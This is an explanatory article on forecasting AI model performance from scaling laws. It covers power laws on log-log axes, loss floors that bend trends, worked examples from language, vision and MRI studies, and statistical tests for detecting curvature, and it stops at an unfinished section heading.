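# When Scaling Trends Bend: Extrapolating Straight Lines on Logarithmic Axes to Larger AI Models

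## Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Training a large AI model is expensive, so developers want to predict its performance first. A common method is to train several much smaller models, plot their performance against their size or cost on logarithmic axes, and extend a straight line through the points to the planned model. This forecast assumes that the larger model will fall on the same line as the smaller ones. Researchers call the regularities behind this practice scaling laws. They also use scaling laws to decide how to split a budget between a bigger model and more training data, which *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats as the core of the subject.

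### What goes on the two axes

The vertical axis usually shows loss. A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". After the model reads the first three words, its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The penalty is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if that probability was 0.5, and 3.0 nats if it was 0.05. Loss is the average penalty over many tokens, so lower is better. Some authors report the same number as log-perplexity or cross-entropy.

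Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to write code or solve science problems. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, researchers can still use loss to forecast how strong a model will be once pretraining ends. Loss may also come to be used in policy. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards.

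The horizontal axis shows scale, which can mean any of three quantities. Parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training tokens (D) are the amount of text it processes, counting repeated text each time. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations the training takes. For ordinary language models C is roughly 6 × N × D, so a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. To interpret a plot against one of these quantities, the reader must know how the experimenter set the others. The experimenter either holds them fixed or chooses the best values within a budget (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*).

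In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the loss of OpenAI's models against release date rather than training compute. They found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Model size, data and training methods can all change between releases, so a steeper line over time does not show whether the line against compute has steepened, stayed straight or flattened. Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

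### From pilot runs to a forecast

The forecaster trains a few pilot models of increasing scale, with the same design and the same kind of data, and fits a line to their losses. They then extend the line to the planned scale to forecast the loss there. A careful forecaster also leaves the largest pilots (the held-out scales) out of the fit and checks whether the line predicts their losses.

*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) extrapolates error, rather than loss, for models that reason by generating one image frame after another. The researchers trained these models at sizes from 7.6 million to 130 million parameters, with five runs per size, and fitted a line to the median errors. On text tasks, the median error fell from 0.174 to 0.064 over that range. They then compared the line with a held-out model of 458 million parameters, whose error was 2% below the line on the text tasks and 8% above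 it on a task of tracing curves.

Those forecasts are good, but their extrapolation distance (the ratio of the forecasted scale to the largest scale in the fit) was only about 3.5. By comparison, Toby Ord estimates in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

### The power law

The line in these plots stands for a power law, a relation of the form

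y = b · x^(−α)

where y is the loss, x is the scale, and b and α are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log b − α · log x

which is the equation of a straight line if the axes show log y and log x. The number b sets the height of the line, and the exponent α sets its steepness. The implication also runs the other way: if the steepness is the same everywhere on a log-log plot, the relation must be a power law.

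A constant slope means that multiplying scale by a given factor always multiplies loss by the same factor. Ten times the scale multiplies the loss by 10^(−α). With α = 0.05, that is about 0.89, so each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss requires multiplying scale by 2^(1/α), which for α = 0.05 is 2^20, or about a million. Ord reads the same figure off the best-known plot of loss against compute, from OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. He adds that this is easy to miss because the plot gives half an order of magnitude on the vertical axis the same length as many orders of magnitude on the horizontal axis.

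Exponents differ a great deal between tasks. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured them at Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, using about 50 years of processor time. They cut large training sets into shards, each roughly twice the size of the last, searched for the best model for each shard, and plotted its error against the amount of data. The last two columns below are calculated from their exponents.

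| Task and measure | Exponent | Error after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words (loss) | 0.066 | 86% | about 39,000 times |
| Predicting characters (loss) | 0.094 | 81% | about 1,600 times |
| Translation (token errors) | 0.128 | 74% | about 220 times |
| Speech recognition (character errors) | 0.299 | 50% | about 10 times |
| Image classification (first guess wrong) | 0.309 | 49% | about 9 times |

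The word-prediction shards ran from 0.1% to 40% of the full data set, a 400-fold range. Halving the loss would therefore take a range almost a hundred times wider than the one in which anyone had checked the line. When the exponent is small, forecasters have to extrapolate a long way to predict a substantial drop in loss.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better designs and training methods lowered the whole line without changing its slope. For character models, changing the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) reduced loss by about 5% at every data size. Such an improvement changes b but keeps the line straight.

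### Log-log and semi-log lines

A semi-log plot looks much the same, but only its scale axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that each tenfold increase in scale adds the same number of points to a score. Benchmark results often appear this way. For instance, the chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024 shows accuracy on a mathematics contest rising in roughly straight lines against compute on a logarithmic axis.

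The terms for the two plots are ambiguous, and "log-linear" can mean either. A 2001 study described model size as growing "log-linearly" with data, and Hestness and colleagues found that its models followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.72. They also thought it curious that a 2017 study of image classification described accuracy as increasing "logarithmically", because their own measurements of error in that field followed a power law.

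The choice of axes affects what a line predicts beyond the data. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly at one scale and 70% at ten times that scale. A semi-log line through the accuracies and a log-log line through the error rates, 40% and 30%, both fit these results exactly. The semi-log line adds ten percentage points per tenfold increase in scale, so it reaches 80% at the next step, 100% two steps later and an impossible 110% after that. The log-log line multiplies the error by 0.75 at each step, so it gives accuracies of 77.5%, 83%, 87% and 90.5% over the same four steps and never reaches 100%.

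Even with more pilot runs, a power law can be hard to distinguish from a straight line on semi-log axes. When α is small, x^(−α) is close to 1 − α · ln x, which is a straight line on those axes. For α = 0.05 and a tenfold increase in x, the loss falls to 89.1% of its starting value under the power law and 88.5% under the semi-log line, a difference that ordinary variation between training runs could hide. Over a 10,000-fold increase, it falls to 63% and 54%.

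"The curve is flattening" is an incomplete statement unless the speaker names the axes. A perfect power law in loss is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but the same trend flattens steadily from left to right when the vertical axis is linear.

The two kinds of line also differ in how much compute further progress requires. Ord points out that on a semi-log line, each further point of accuracy multiplies the compute by a fixed factor, so compute grows exponentially with the score. On a log-log line, compute grows as a power of the improvement. This is milder in principle, but an exponent of 0.05 means compute grows as the 20th power, which is also severe in practice.

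### Diminishing returns are already in the line

Suppose the loss is 4.00 after one unit of compute and α is 0.05. The next nine units reduce it to 3.57, a drop of about 0.05 per unit. The next 90 units reduce it to 3.18, a drop of about 0.004 per unit. The drop per unit has fallen by a factor of eleven, even though every point lies exactly on the straight line.

Confusion over this was common in late 2024, after Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model, called Orion internally, had fallen short of the company's hopes and that three leading developers were seeing diminishing returns. The economist Scott Sumner took the report as support for his own doubts in the Econlib post *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in the comments that developers had measured the diminishing returns in detail and used the resulting power laws to design their models.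 "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," he wrote. In his view, a result worse than the power law had predicted would be news. According to a note on his site, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, people who speak of diminishing returns in scaling should mean performance below the extrapolated line.

Gwern thought the rumours were too vague to show whether this had happened. If the new model had used only ten times the compute of GPT-4, the trend implied a modest gain. If it had used a hundred times as much and still predicted text poorly, the trend in loss had failed. The model might also have predicted text as well as expected but scored lower than hoped on benchmarks, in which case the trend in loss still held, but lower loss had not brought the expected gain in useful ability.

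Ord and Gwern differ more in tone than in substance. Ord reads the scaling laws as evidence of poor but predictable returns, and he thinks enthusiasts overlook that the returns are poor. Gwern complains about sceptics who present the predictable part as a discovery. Both accept that a straight line on logarithmic axes already implies diminishing returns, so diminishing returns are not evidence of a bend. Ord does identify one actual bend. In the 2022 Chinchilla study, by Google's DeepMind laboratory, the curve of loss against compute is not quite straight on log-log axes, and further improvement takes more compute than a power law would imply.

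### Which way a bend throws the forecast

The local slope of a curve is its steepness at one scale. On a log-log plot of loss, a trend bends when the local slope changes. If pilot models follow a line with α = 0.05 and the largest has a loss of 3.00, the extended line predicts a loss of 2.38 for a planned model with 100 times the compute of that pilot.

If the slope beyond the pilots is only 0.03, the curve descends more slowly than the line and ends above it, at 2.61. The forecast overshoots, because the large model performs worse than predicted. If the slope is 0.07, the curve drops below the line to 2.17, and the forecast undershoots because the model performs better than predicted. Both terms refer to performance, whichever direction on the axis is better, so a forecast of a benchmark score, where higher is better, overshoots when the real score falls below the line.

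The bend can begin within the range of the pilot runs. If the curve is already flattening gently there, a line fitted to the runs crosses it twice. Beyond the second crossing, the curve lies above the line and the gap keeps growing. In the example with slopes of 0.05 and 0.03, the loss is 10% higher than forecast at 100 times the pilot scale and 20% higher at 10,000 times.

A 10% error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. The original line reaches a loss of 2.61 at 16 times the compute of the largest pilot, but a developer would need 100 times the compute to reach that loss. When the exponent is larger, a similar percentage error corresponds to a smaller error in scale. In *Pixel is All You Need*, where the line had an exponent of 0.34, an 8% overshoot meant that the 458-million-parameter model performed as the line predicted for a model with about 365 million parameters.

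Larger models can also do better than a fitted curve predicts. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that a single power law plus a constant, fitted to all the runs, overestimated the loss at large scales. A curve with two power-law terms captured the trend that the single power law missed.

### Three regions

A sketch by Hestness and colleagues is the standard picture of where such bends come from. It plots error against the amount of training data on log-log axes and divides the curve into three regions. The curve is nearly flat in the small-data region on the left, where models have too few examples to do better than guessing. It falls in a straight line in the power-law region in the middle. In the irreducible-error region on the right, it levels off towards a floor that more data can't lower, because some of what the model has to predict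 is random and some of the labels are wrong.

Pilot runs from the left-hand stretch of the sketch give a nearly flat line, and extending it badly underestimates later improvement. In the Baidu experiments, image classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category had a loss near 6.9, which is what random guessing among 1,000 categories produces. With more pictures, the loss began the steep decline shown in the table above. If the pilot runs come from the middle of the sketch, extending the line overestimates improvement once the larger model nears the floor.

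Hestness and colleagues observed the middle stretch in every field they tested and the guessing plateau in image classification. They confirmed the irreducible-error region only on toy problems, so for real tasks the right-hand part of the sketch was based on theory.

The researchers also saw curves level off early for other reasons. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while a model with 87 million stayed close to the line for longer. Their word-prediction models began to drift above the line at 10% of the data set, but most of that gap closed when the researchers retuned the batch size and learning rate, two training settings. A larger or better-tuned model went below each plateau, so neither was the floor.

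## How a floor on the loss bends the line

A true floor applies to every model, however large or well tuned, unlike the early plateaus in the Baidu experiments. It also bends the curve long before the loss gets close, so it can make a forecast wrong even when the loss in every pilot run is well above the floor.

For text, the floor is the average penalty that even an ideal predictor, which knew the exact probability of every possible next word, would still pay. This is the entropy of the text. Researchers usually allow for it by adding a constant to the power law:

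L(x) = E + A · x^(−α)

Here E is the floor and A · x^(−α) is the excess loss, the part that more scale can remove. If E is zero, the formula is the pure power law from the previous section.

### Why the slope shrinks

The local slope on a log-log plot is the derivative of log L with respect to log x, which equals x · L′(x) / L(x). Differentiating the formula gives L′(x) = −α · A · x^(−α−1). Multiplying by x turns this into −α · A · x^(−α), which is −α times the excess loss. The result is

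slope of log L = −α · (L − E) / L

The local slope is α times the fraction of the loss that lies above the floor. It is α/2 when the floor makes up half of the loss, and α/10 when the floor makes up 90%. As x grows, L approaches E and the slope shrinks towards zero.

The excess loss behaves differently. Taking logarithms of L − E = A · x^(−α) gives

log(L − E) = log A − α · log x

which is a straight line with slope −α at every scale. The converse also holds, as Zhao and Ren show by integrating a constant slope.

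An exponent measured on the raw loss is always smaller than the exponent of the excess loss, often by a large factor, because the raw loss includes a floor that does not shrink with scale. This difference is easy to miss when comparing studies.

### A line that falls through the floor

The best-known fit of this kind comes from the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data to the losses of more than 400 language models. If the supply of training text is unlimited, the data term vanishes and the formula becomes

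L(N) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34

Suppose a forecaster trains two pilot models, with 100 million and one billion parameters, and draws a log-log line through their losses.

| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Share of loss above the floor | Local slope | Loss from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 2.46 | 31% | −0.107 | 2.46 |
| 10^9 | 2.04 | 17% | −0.059 | 2.04 |
| 10^10 | 1.85 | 9% | −0.030 | 1.70 |
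| 10^11 | 1.76 | 4% | −0.014 | 1.41 |

The line's slope of −0.081 is about right between the pilots but too steep everywhere beyond that range. At ten billion parameters, the line predicts a loss that is 0.16 nats too low. According to the formula, a model would need roughly 240 trillion parameters to reach that loss. The line crosses the floor shortly after ten billion parameters, and at 100 billion it predicts a loss of 1.41, which no model could reach.

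The forecaster might have noticed the bend with a third pilot. At 316 million parameters, halfway between the other two pilots on a logarithmic axis, the formula gives a loss of 2.21 and the line gives 2.24. The forecaster would have to distinguish this 1.4% gap from ordinary variation between runs. A pilot with ten million parameters would show the bend more clearly, because the formula gives 3.38 there and the line, extended backwards, gives 2.97.

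The example shows how the mechanism works and is not a current estimate of how language models scale. Other researchers have since re-estimated the constants, and nobody trains a model on unlimited text.

### Is the line bending, or did nobody subtract the floor?

One objection is that the bend is an artefact of plotting the wrong quantity. The loss is the sum of the entropy of the data and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the extra loss that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Training can reduce only the divergence. If the forecaster subtracts the entropy and plots the divergence, the trend is straight again and can keep falling indefinitely on a logarithmic axis.

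This is correct for a curve that follows the formula exactly, but the forecast of 1.41 is still wrong because it came from extending the raw line. Returns also diminish along a straight line in excess loss, as they do for any power law. In the example, each halving of the excess loss takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, but it lowers the loss by 0.39 nats starting from 100 million parameters and by only 0.04 starting from 100 billion.

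Many researchers include a floor when they fit scaling laws, but not all do. Earlier researchers had fitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on 300 billion tokens each, without one. When Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) added a floor in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, the exponent nearly doubled and the mean squared error of the fit fell almost tenfold. *Model Steering* (2025) also omits the floor. It compares two ways of training vision-language models by fitting a pure power law to their error rates on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and treats the steeper line as the better scaling law. If those error rates have a floor, each fitted slope depends on both the true exponent and how far the method's error rates are from the floor.

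The more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the floor. The two pilot losses in the example fit any floor below 2.04, and each floor implies a different exponent and forecast.

| Assumed floor | Inferred exponent | Forecast at 10^10 | Forecast at 10^11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 1.70 | 1.41 |
| 1.60 | 0.29 | 1.83 | 1.72 |
| 1.69 | 0.34 | 1.85 | 1.76 |
| 1.82 | 0.46 | 1.90 | 1.85 |

All four curves pass exactly through both pilots. The last floor, 1.82, is the value Barkeshli and colleagues obtained when they refitted the Chinchilla formula to data recovered from the original study. Any positive floor in the table gives a much better forecast than no floor, but the inferred exponent still ranges from 0.29 to 0.46.

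Subtracting the wrong floor can also create a bend where there was none. Suppose the true floor is 1.69 and the forecaster subtracts 1.60. The remainder still contains 0.09 nats that scaling can't remove, so its log-log plot flattens, with the slope falling from 0.29 between the two pilots to 0.19 between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. If the forecaster subtracts 1.75 instead, the remainder approaches zero too early and the plot steepens, with the slope rising from 0.39 to 0.86 over the same steps. An error of 0.06 nats can therefore make steady progress look like dramatic acceleration. Barkeshli and colleagues note more generally that fitting a line to the excess loss requires an extremely accurate floor, especially at the largest scales, and that researchers often can't get one without first fitting the whole curve.

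### Where estimates of the floor come from

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret their constant as the "entropy of natural text", the loss of an ideal predictor. Barkeshli and colleagues object that natural language has no intrinsic entropy of this kind, because there is no true generating process to define the probabilities. Entropy is well defined for an artificial language that a simple program generates from word-pair frequencies, but for real text researchers can only extrapolate from the losses of models, and the answer depends on which models they use. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own transformers, which had two layers and could process only 100 tokens at a time, they got a floor of 2.80 nats per token. Their text and tokenization differed from those of the Chinchilla study, so the two floors aren't strictly comparable. But a model limited to 100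 tokens can't use longer patterns, however wide it is, so its floor partly reflects the model's limits.

The floor can't be higher than the lowest loss that a model has already reached. *LLMs on the Line* (2025), a study of how losses on different data sets relate to each other, normally estimates the floor from a fitted curve. Where all the available models share the same size or the same amount of data, it uses the lowest observed loss instead, which implies that the best model has no excess loss.

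*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) shows how far apart the two methods can be. Its loss is in bits per byte, which uses base-2 logarithms and counts bytes of text instead of tokens. Extrapolation from publicly released models gives a working floor of 0.593, while the lowest loss among the reference models is 0.638, achieved by Kimi-K2-Base. The researchers repeat their analysis with the floor at each of these values. Moving it from the lower value to the upper one halves the excess loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which has a loss of 0.682 in the same test.

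A forecaster has to fit the floor, the exponent and the constant A together, so an error in one carries over to the others. Zhao and Ren illustrate a forecast with a 90% error band that widens with extrapolation distance, and they point out that the band assumes a known floor. A realistic band would be wider. The error can go in either direction. A fitted floor that is too high makes the forecast too pessimistic, which may have happened in the experiments with logarithmic-time momentum schedules.

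### Vision transformers flatten at both ends

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) provides one of the clearest measured cases. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers, at Google, trained such models with five million to almost two billion parameters on up to three billion images. They varied model size, number of images and length of training together, using from less than one core-day of compute (one processor core running for a day) to more than 10,000 core-days. They plotted error against training compute and traced the frontier, which is the lowest error achieved with each amount of compute.

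Over more than two orders of magnitude of compute, the frontier was a straight line on log-log axes. It flattened at both ends, and the researchers described it with the formula

error = a · (C + d)^(−b) + c

The constant c is the floor, and d bends the curve at the low-compute end. A model with almost no compute can still guess the most common category and sometimes be right, so the smallest models had lower error than the straight line implied.

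Their published results show the flattening at the top. The table below lists six models near the frontier. After pretraining, the researchers gave each model ten labelled examples per ImageNet category and measured its error. Compute is calculated as images processed times operations per image, relative to the first row, and the slopes from the two preceding columns.

| Model size (parameters) | Relative compute | Error | Slope since the previous row |
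|---|---|---|---|
| 87 million | 1 | 35.7% | |
| 86 million, smaller patches | 4 | 27.6% | −0.18 |
| 303 million | 14 | 23.2% | −0.14 |
| 1.0 billion | 61 | 18.7% | −0.15 |
| 1.0 billion, trained longer | 184 | 16.7% | −0.10 |
| 1.8 billion | 1,390 | 15.1% | −0.05 |

A line through the first four rows has a slope of about −0.16. Extended from the fourth row to the last, it predicts an error of about 11%, but the model's actual error was 15.1%.

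Zhai and colleagues concluded that even an infinitely large model would have some error, and saw this as support for the idea that ImageNet itself has a performance ceiling. That is plausible, since on a relabelled version of the test images their largest model barely improved on its predecessor, with 90.81% correct against 90.72%. But only a few very large runs determine the constant c, and some of the flattening may come from limited data. The largest models were still improving when the training set grew from one to three billion images, the most the researchers had. A small model can also plateau at a much higher error than larger models reach. One with 5.5 million parameters had an error of about 48% whether it trained on 300 million images or three billion.

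More recent vision studies have mostly kept the constant. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that error approaches a minimum as pretraining data, fine-tuning data or model size grows, but this minimum is a fitted value that no model reached. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) tested a formula of the same form as Zhai's. They trained two kinds of vision-language model, CLIP and MaMMUT, on up to three billion image-text pairs, fitted the curve to ImageNet error against compute, and forecast the accuracy of models trained on 12.8 billion pairs.

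Nezhurina and colleagues predicted 79.6% for CLIP, with a 95% confidence interval from 78.8% to 80.4%. A model that another group had trained scored 79.2%, within the interval. For MaMMUT they predicted 82.0%, with an interval from 81.5% to 82.6%, but the model they then trained and released scored 80.3%, well below the interval. So even a curve with a floor can overshoot, though the floor may not be the cause. The forecasts assumed fresh data, and both large models saw each image-text pair about nine times. They mention this repetition as a possible reason why their CLIP forecast was slightly high.

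### Image reconstruction slows as training sets grow

In *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction*, Klug and Heckel (2023) scaled the number of training images instead of compute. They studied networks that turn a noisy or incomplete measurement into a clean picture. For each training-set size, they tried networks of many sizes and kept the best, so that too small a network wouldn't limit the results on a large training set.

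The denoising experiments used between 100 and 100,000 ImageNet photographs with added noise to train two designs: the U-Net, a widely used convolutional network, and SwinIR, a transformer. The magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) experiments used 50 to 50,000 images to train U-Nets to reconstruct brain scans from a quarter of the usual measurements. In each case, on a log-log plot of quality score (higher is better) against training set size, one straight line fitted the smaller training sets and a much flatter one fitted the larger sets.

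| Task and network | Exponent for small sets | Exponent for large sets | Where the slope changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, U-Net | 0.0048 | 0.0019 | about 6,000 images |
| Denoising, SwinIR | 0.0050 | 0.0017 | a few thousand images |
| MRI, U-Net | 0.0072 | 0.0026 | 2,500 to 5,000 images |

The denoising exponents are tiny partly because the score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is itself a logarithm of the squared error. At the 32 decibels that a U-Net reached with 10,000 images, an exponent of 0.0048 means that ten times the images adds about 0.36 decibels, or cuts the squared error by 8%. With an exponent of 0.0019, the gain is 0.14 decibels, or 3%. Someone who extended the first line from 6,000 to 100,000 images would overshoot by roughly a quarter of a decibel. That error matters because the largest SwinIR in the study set new records on four test sets by only 0.05 to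 0.22 decibels.

Klug and Heckel considered two other explanations for the slowdown. The first was that the networks might have been too small. Adding parameters to the U-Net, however, no longer helped at 10,000 and 30,000 images. SwinIR still benefited from more parameters, but that benefit would have had to continue up to about 12 billion parameters to restore the earlier slope, and the largest network had 129 million. The second was that the added photographs might have been too similar to those already in the set. To test this, they enlarged a set of 3,000 images to 10,000 with pictures from other collections, and the U-Net did very slightly worse than with ImageNet pictures alone.

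They then built a toy denoising problem simple enough that they could calculate the floor, which is the error of the best possible linear method. The raw error flattened on log-log axes, but it followed a roughly straight line once they subtracted the floor. They didn't know the floor for real images, so they plotted the raw scores and accepted that the exponents would be smaller than the true ones. Their measurements match what a floor would produce, but two straight segments can't rule out that the error above the floor also began to fall more slowly.

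The study concluded that even millions of images would bring only marginal gains. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (Shang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) complicates that conclusion. Shang, Zhan and colleagues turned ordinary photographs into 1.1 million simulated scans by calculating what a scanner would have measured, then increased model size up to 567 million parameters. Models trained on these simulations kept improving on real scans from several unfamiliar data sets, with no sign of saturation. Models trained only on real brain scans, from the public collection that Klug and Heckel had used, overfitted as they grew, and beyond a modest size they did worse on unfamiliar scans. Shang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because real scans repeat the same anatomy and settings, so a large collection contains less variety than its size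 suggests.

The two results are compatible because Klug and Heckel increased the number of images and tested on scans of the same kind, while Shang and colleagues increased model size and tested mainly on scans of other kinds. Klug and Heckel had warned that larger and more varied training sets might still help on unfamiliar images. But the comparison shows that a plateau on one data set is weak evidence of where the floor lies for the task in general.

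In other recent work on medical images, gains continue through the whole tested range. In *MosaicMRI* (2026), which covers scans of joints, muscles and bones, going from 10% to 100% of the training data added 1.66 decibels for a U-Net and 3.88 for a vision transformer. Klug and Heckel had found nearly the same slopes for their two designs, so that similarity doesn't hold for every task. For *EUReCA* (2026), researchers trained a network for cone-beam CT, a type of X-ray scan, on 250 to 9,804 cases. PSNR rose by 1.3 to 1.7 decibels and was still rising at the largest size. A second score, structural similarity, flattened earlier. It has a maximum of 1, and such a ceiling can bend a trend on its own. Klug and Heckel used structural similarity for their MRI curve, so part of the slowdown there may come from the score's ceiling.

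Loss can also level off with model size while still following a straight line against the amount of data. *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (2025) describes models that learn to fill in missing parts of brain-activity recordings. Their loss on new recordings from the same source followed a power law in the amount of training data. The researchers also fitted a line for model size to the three smallest models, but the gains from larger models stopped at about 37 million parameters. If the loss had been close to its floor, more data should have stopped helping too. The gains from size more likely stopped because of the amount of data or the training settings, which were the same for every model.

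## Testing whether a trend is straight

A forecaster has only a handful of losses, each shifted a little by chance, instead of the smooth curves in the previous section, and must judge from them whether the slope is changing. Several tests can help, but all of them work poorly when the pilots are few and close together in scale, which is common because large pilots are expensive.

### A bend smaller than the noise

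Suppose a forecaster trains five pilot models, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis between 100 million and one billion parameters, and their losses follow the Chinchilla formula, L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34. The table compares the loss from the formula with the loss predicted by the best-fitting log-log line through the five pilots.

| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
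| 100 million | 2.464 | 2.447 | +0.017 |
| 178 million | 2.327 | 2.335 | −0.009 |
| 316 million | 2.214 | 2.229 | −0.015 |
| 562 million | 2.120 | 2.127 | −0.007 |
| 1 billion | 2.044 | 2.030 | +0.014 |
| 10 billion (forecast) | 1.852 | 1.684 | +0.168 |

The fitted line is within 0.017 nats of every pilot, and the previous section's line through the two end pilots is within 0.03. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss varies by 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters. The bend within the pilot range is therefore about the size of the noise. One decade (a tenfold increase) beyond that range, the fitted line is off by 0.17 nats and the line through the end pilots by 0.16.

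R², the usual measure of fit, can be high even when the trend is curved. It is the share of the variation in the data that a line accounts for, so it equals 1 when every point lies on the line. Here R² is 0.992, because the loss falls a long way from the first pilot to the last and almost any downward line accounts for most of that fall. If the five pilots cover 10 million to one billion parameters instead, the line misses the smallest pilot by 0.11 nats, yet R² is still 0.977. A high R² confirms that loss falls steadily with scale, which the forecaster already knew, but it is very weak evidence that the slope is constant.

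### Local slopes and thirds

The simplest test is to compute the slope between the losses at each pair of neighbouring scales, ln(L₂/L₁) / ln(N₂/N₁). If the trend is straight, every pair gives the same slope. In the example, the four slopes are −0.100, −0.087, −0.075 and −0.064, so the trend is steadily flattening.

With real runs, the forecaster would probably not see the bend. Noise of 0.02 nats is about 0.9% of the loss, which gives each slope a standard error of about 0.022, nearly twice the difference between one slope and the next. Spacing the pilots half as far apart would double that error. Neighbouring slopes also share a pilot, so one unlucky run makes one slope too steep and the next too shallow. A zigzag like this is more likely to come from an unlucky run than from a bend.

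A steadier version fits separate lines to the lower, middle and upper thirds of the range and compares their slopes, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with their language models. It makes no assumption about the shape of the curve, and it shows roughly where the slope changes. But each line covers only a third of the runs and a third of the range, so the standard error of its slope is about five times that of a single line fitted to all the runs. With thirty pilots between 100 million and one billion parameters, the lower and upper thirds in the example would have slopes of about −0.098 and −0.065, each with a standard error of 0.012. The difference between them is still less than twice its own standard error.

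### The pattern of residuals

A residual is the measured loss minus the loss on the fitted line. If the trend is straight, the residuals are noise and their signs follow no pattern. If the trend flattens, the residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, as in the last column of the table. If it steepens, the signs reverse.

This test is strong when there are many runs at each scale, because averaging them reduces the noise and leaves the pattern. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) found a bend this way in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*. They trained thousands of language models, with 7.9 million to 930 million parameters, on simulated faulty chips that randomly zero small blocks of numbers during matrix multiplication. They fitted the standard Chinchilla formula, which has a floor and separate terms for model size and data, then averaged the residuals over training lengths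 and repeated runs. The averages curved with model size wherever the chips had faults.

A pattern in the residuals shows that the formula is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. A floor, a shortage of data or poor settings at one end of the range can all produce the same arch. With five pilot runs, a single bad run at one end can also produce the pattern.

### A squared term

The forecaster can turn the arch into a number by adding a squared term to the line:

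ln L = a + b · n + c · n²

Here n is the logarithm of scale, measured from the middle of the range. A straight trend has c = 0. For loss, the trend is flattening if c is positive and steepening if c is negative. The fit also gives a standard error for c, and by convention a value more than two standard errors from zero counts as evidence of a bend.

In the example, the coefficient c on the squared term is 0.055 when n is measured in powers of ten. With five pilot runs and 0.9% noise, its standard error is 0.038, so the test would usually miss the bend. The forecaster would need about fifteen pilot runs in the same range for c to reach two standard errors. With thirty runs, c reaches 2.7 standard errors, while the difference between thirds reaches 1.9. The squared term does better because it uses every run.

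Widening the range helps much more than adding runs, because the standard error of c falls with the square of the range. Three pilots with 10 million, 100 million and one billion parameters give c = 0.065 with a standard error of 0.011, which puts c about six standard errors from zero. These three pilots test for curvature better than thirty pilots within a tenfold range. But a curve with three constants passes exactly through three points, so the forecaster must estimate the noise separately by repeating some runs with new seeds.

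Even a very small squared term can be real if it keeps appearing. Fontanelli and Li (2025) give an example from outside AI in *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law*. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text grows as a power of the text's length. In twenty English novels and other writings, they repeatedly found a squared coefficient of around −0.02. The curves look almost straight on log-log axes, but they all bend the same way.

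McCourt and colleagues added a squared term to the part of their formula that depends on model size. They measured the term's uncertainty with the bootstrap, which means drawing a new set of runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and fitting the curve again. They did this 1,500 times for each fault rate and used the spread of the results as the error bar. The excess loss of models trained with faults fell faster as the models grew, so a straight line through the smaller models would have underestimated the drop at larger sizes.

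McCourt and colleagues' result depends partly on the floor, which they fixed at 1.55 for every fault rate because even their largest models were too far above it for the fit to estimate it. As the previous section showed, subtracting too high a floor creates false steepening, and subtracting too low a floor hides real steepening. Faults seem likely to raise the true floor, in which case a fixed value would hide some of the steepening rather than create it. The researchers also set the squared term to zero for the fault-free models, so they assumed the ordinary trend was straight and measured the others against it.

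A squared term is better for detecting a bend than for forecasting. In the example, the fitted curve gives a loss of 1.89 at ten billion parameters, much closer to the true 1.85 than the straight line's 1.68. But the curve is a parabola, so it eventually turns upward. It reaches its lowest point at about 15 billion parameters, and beyond that it predicts higher loss for larger models.

### Comparing nested curves

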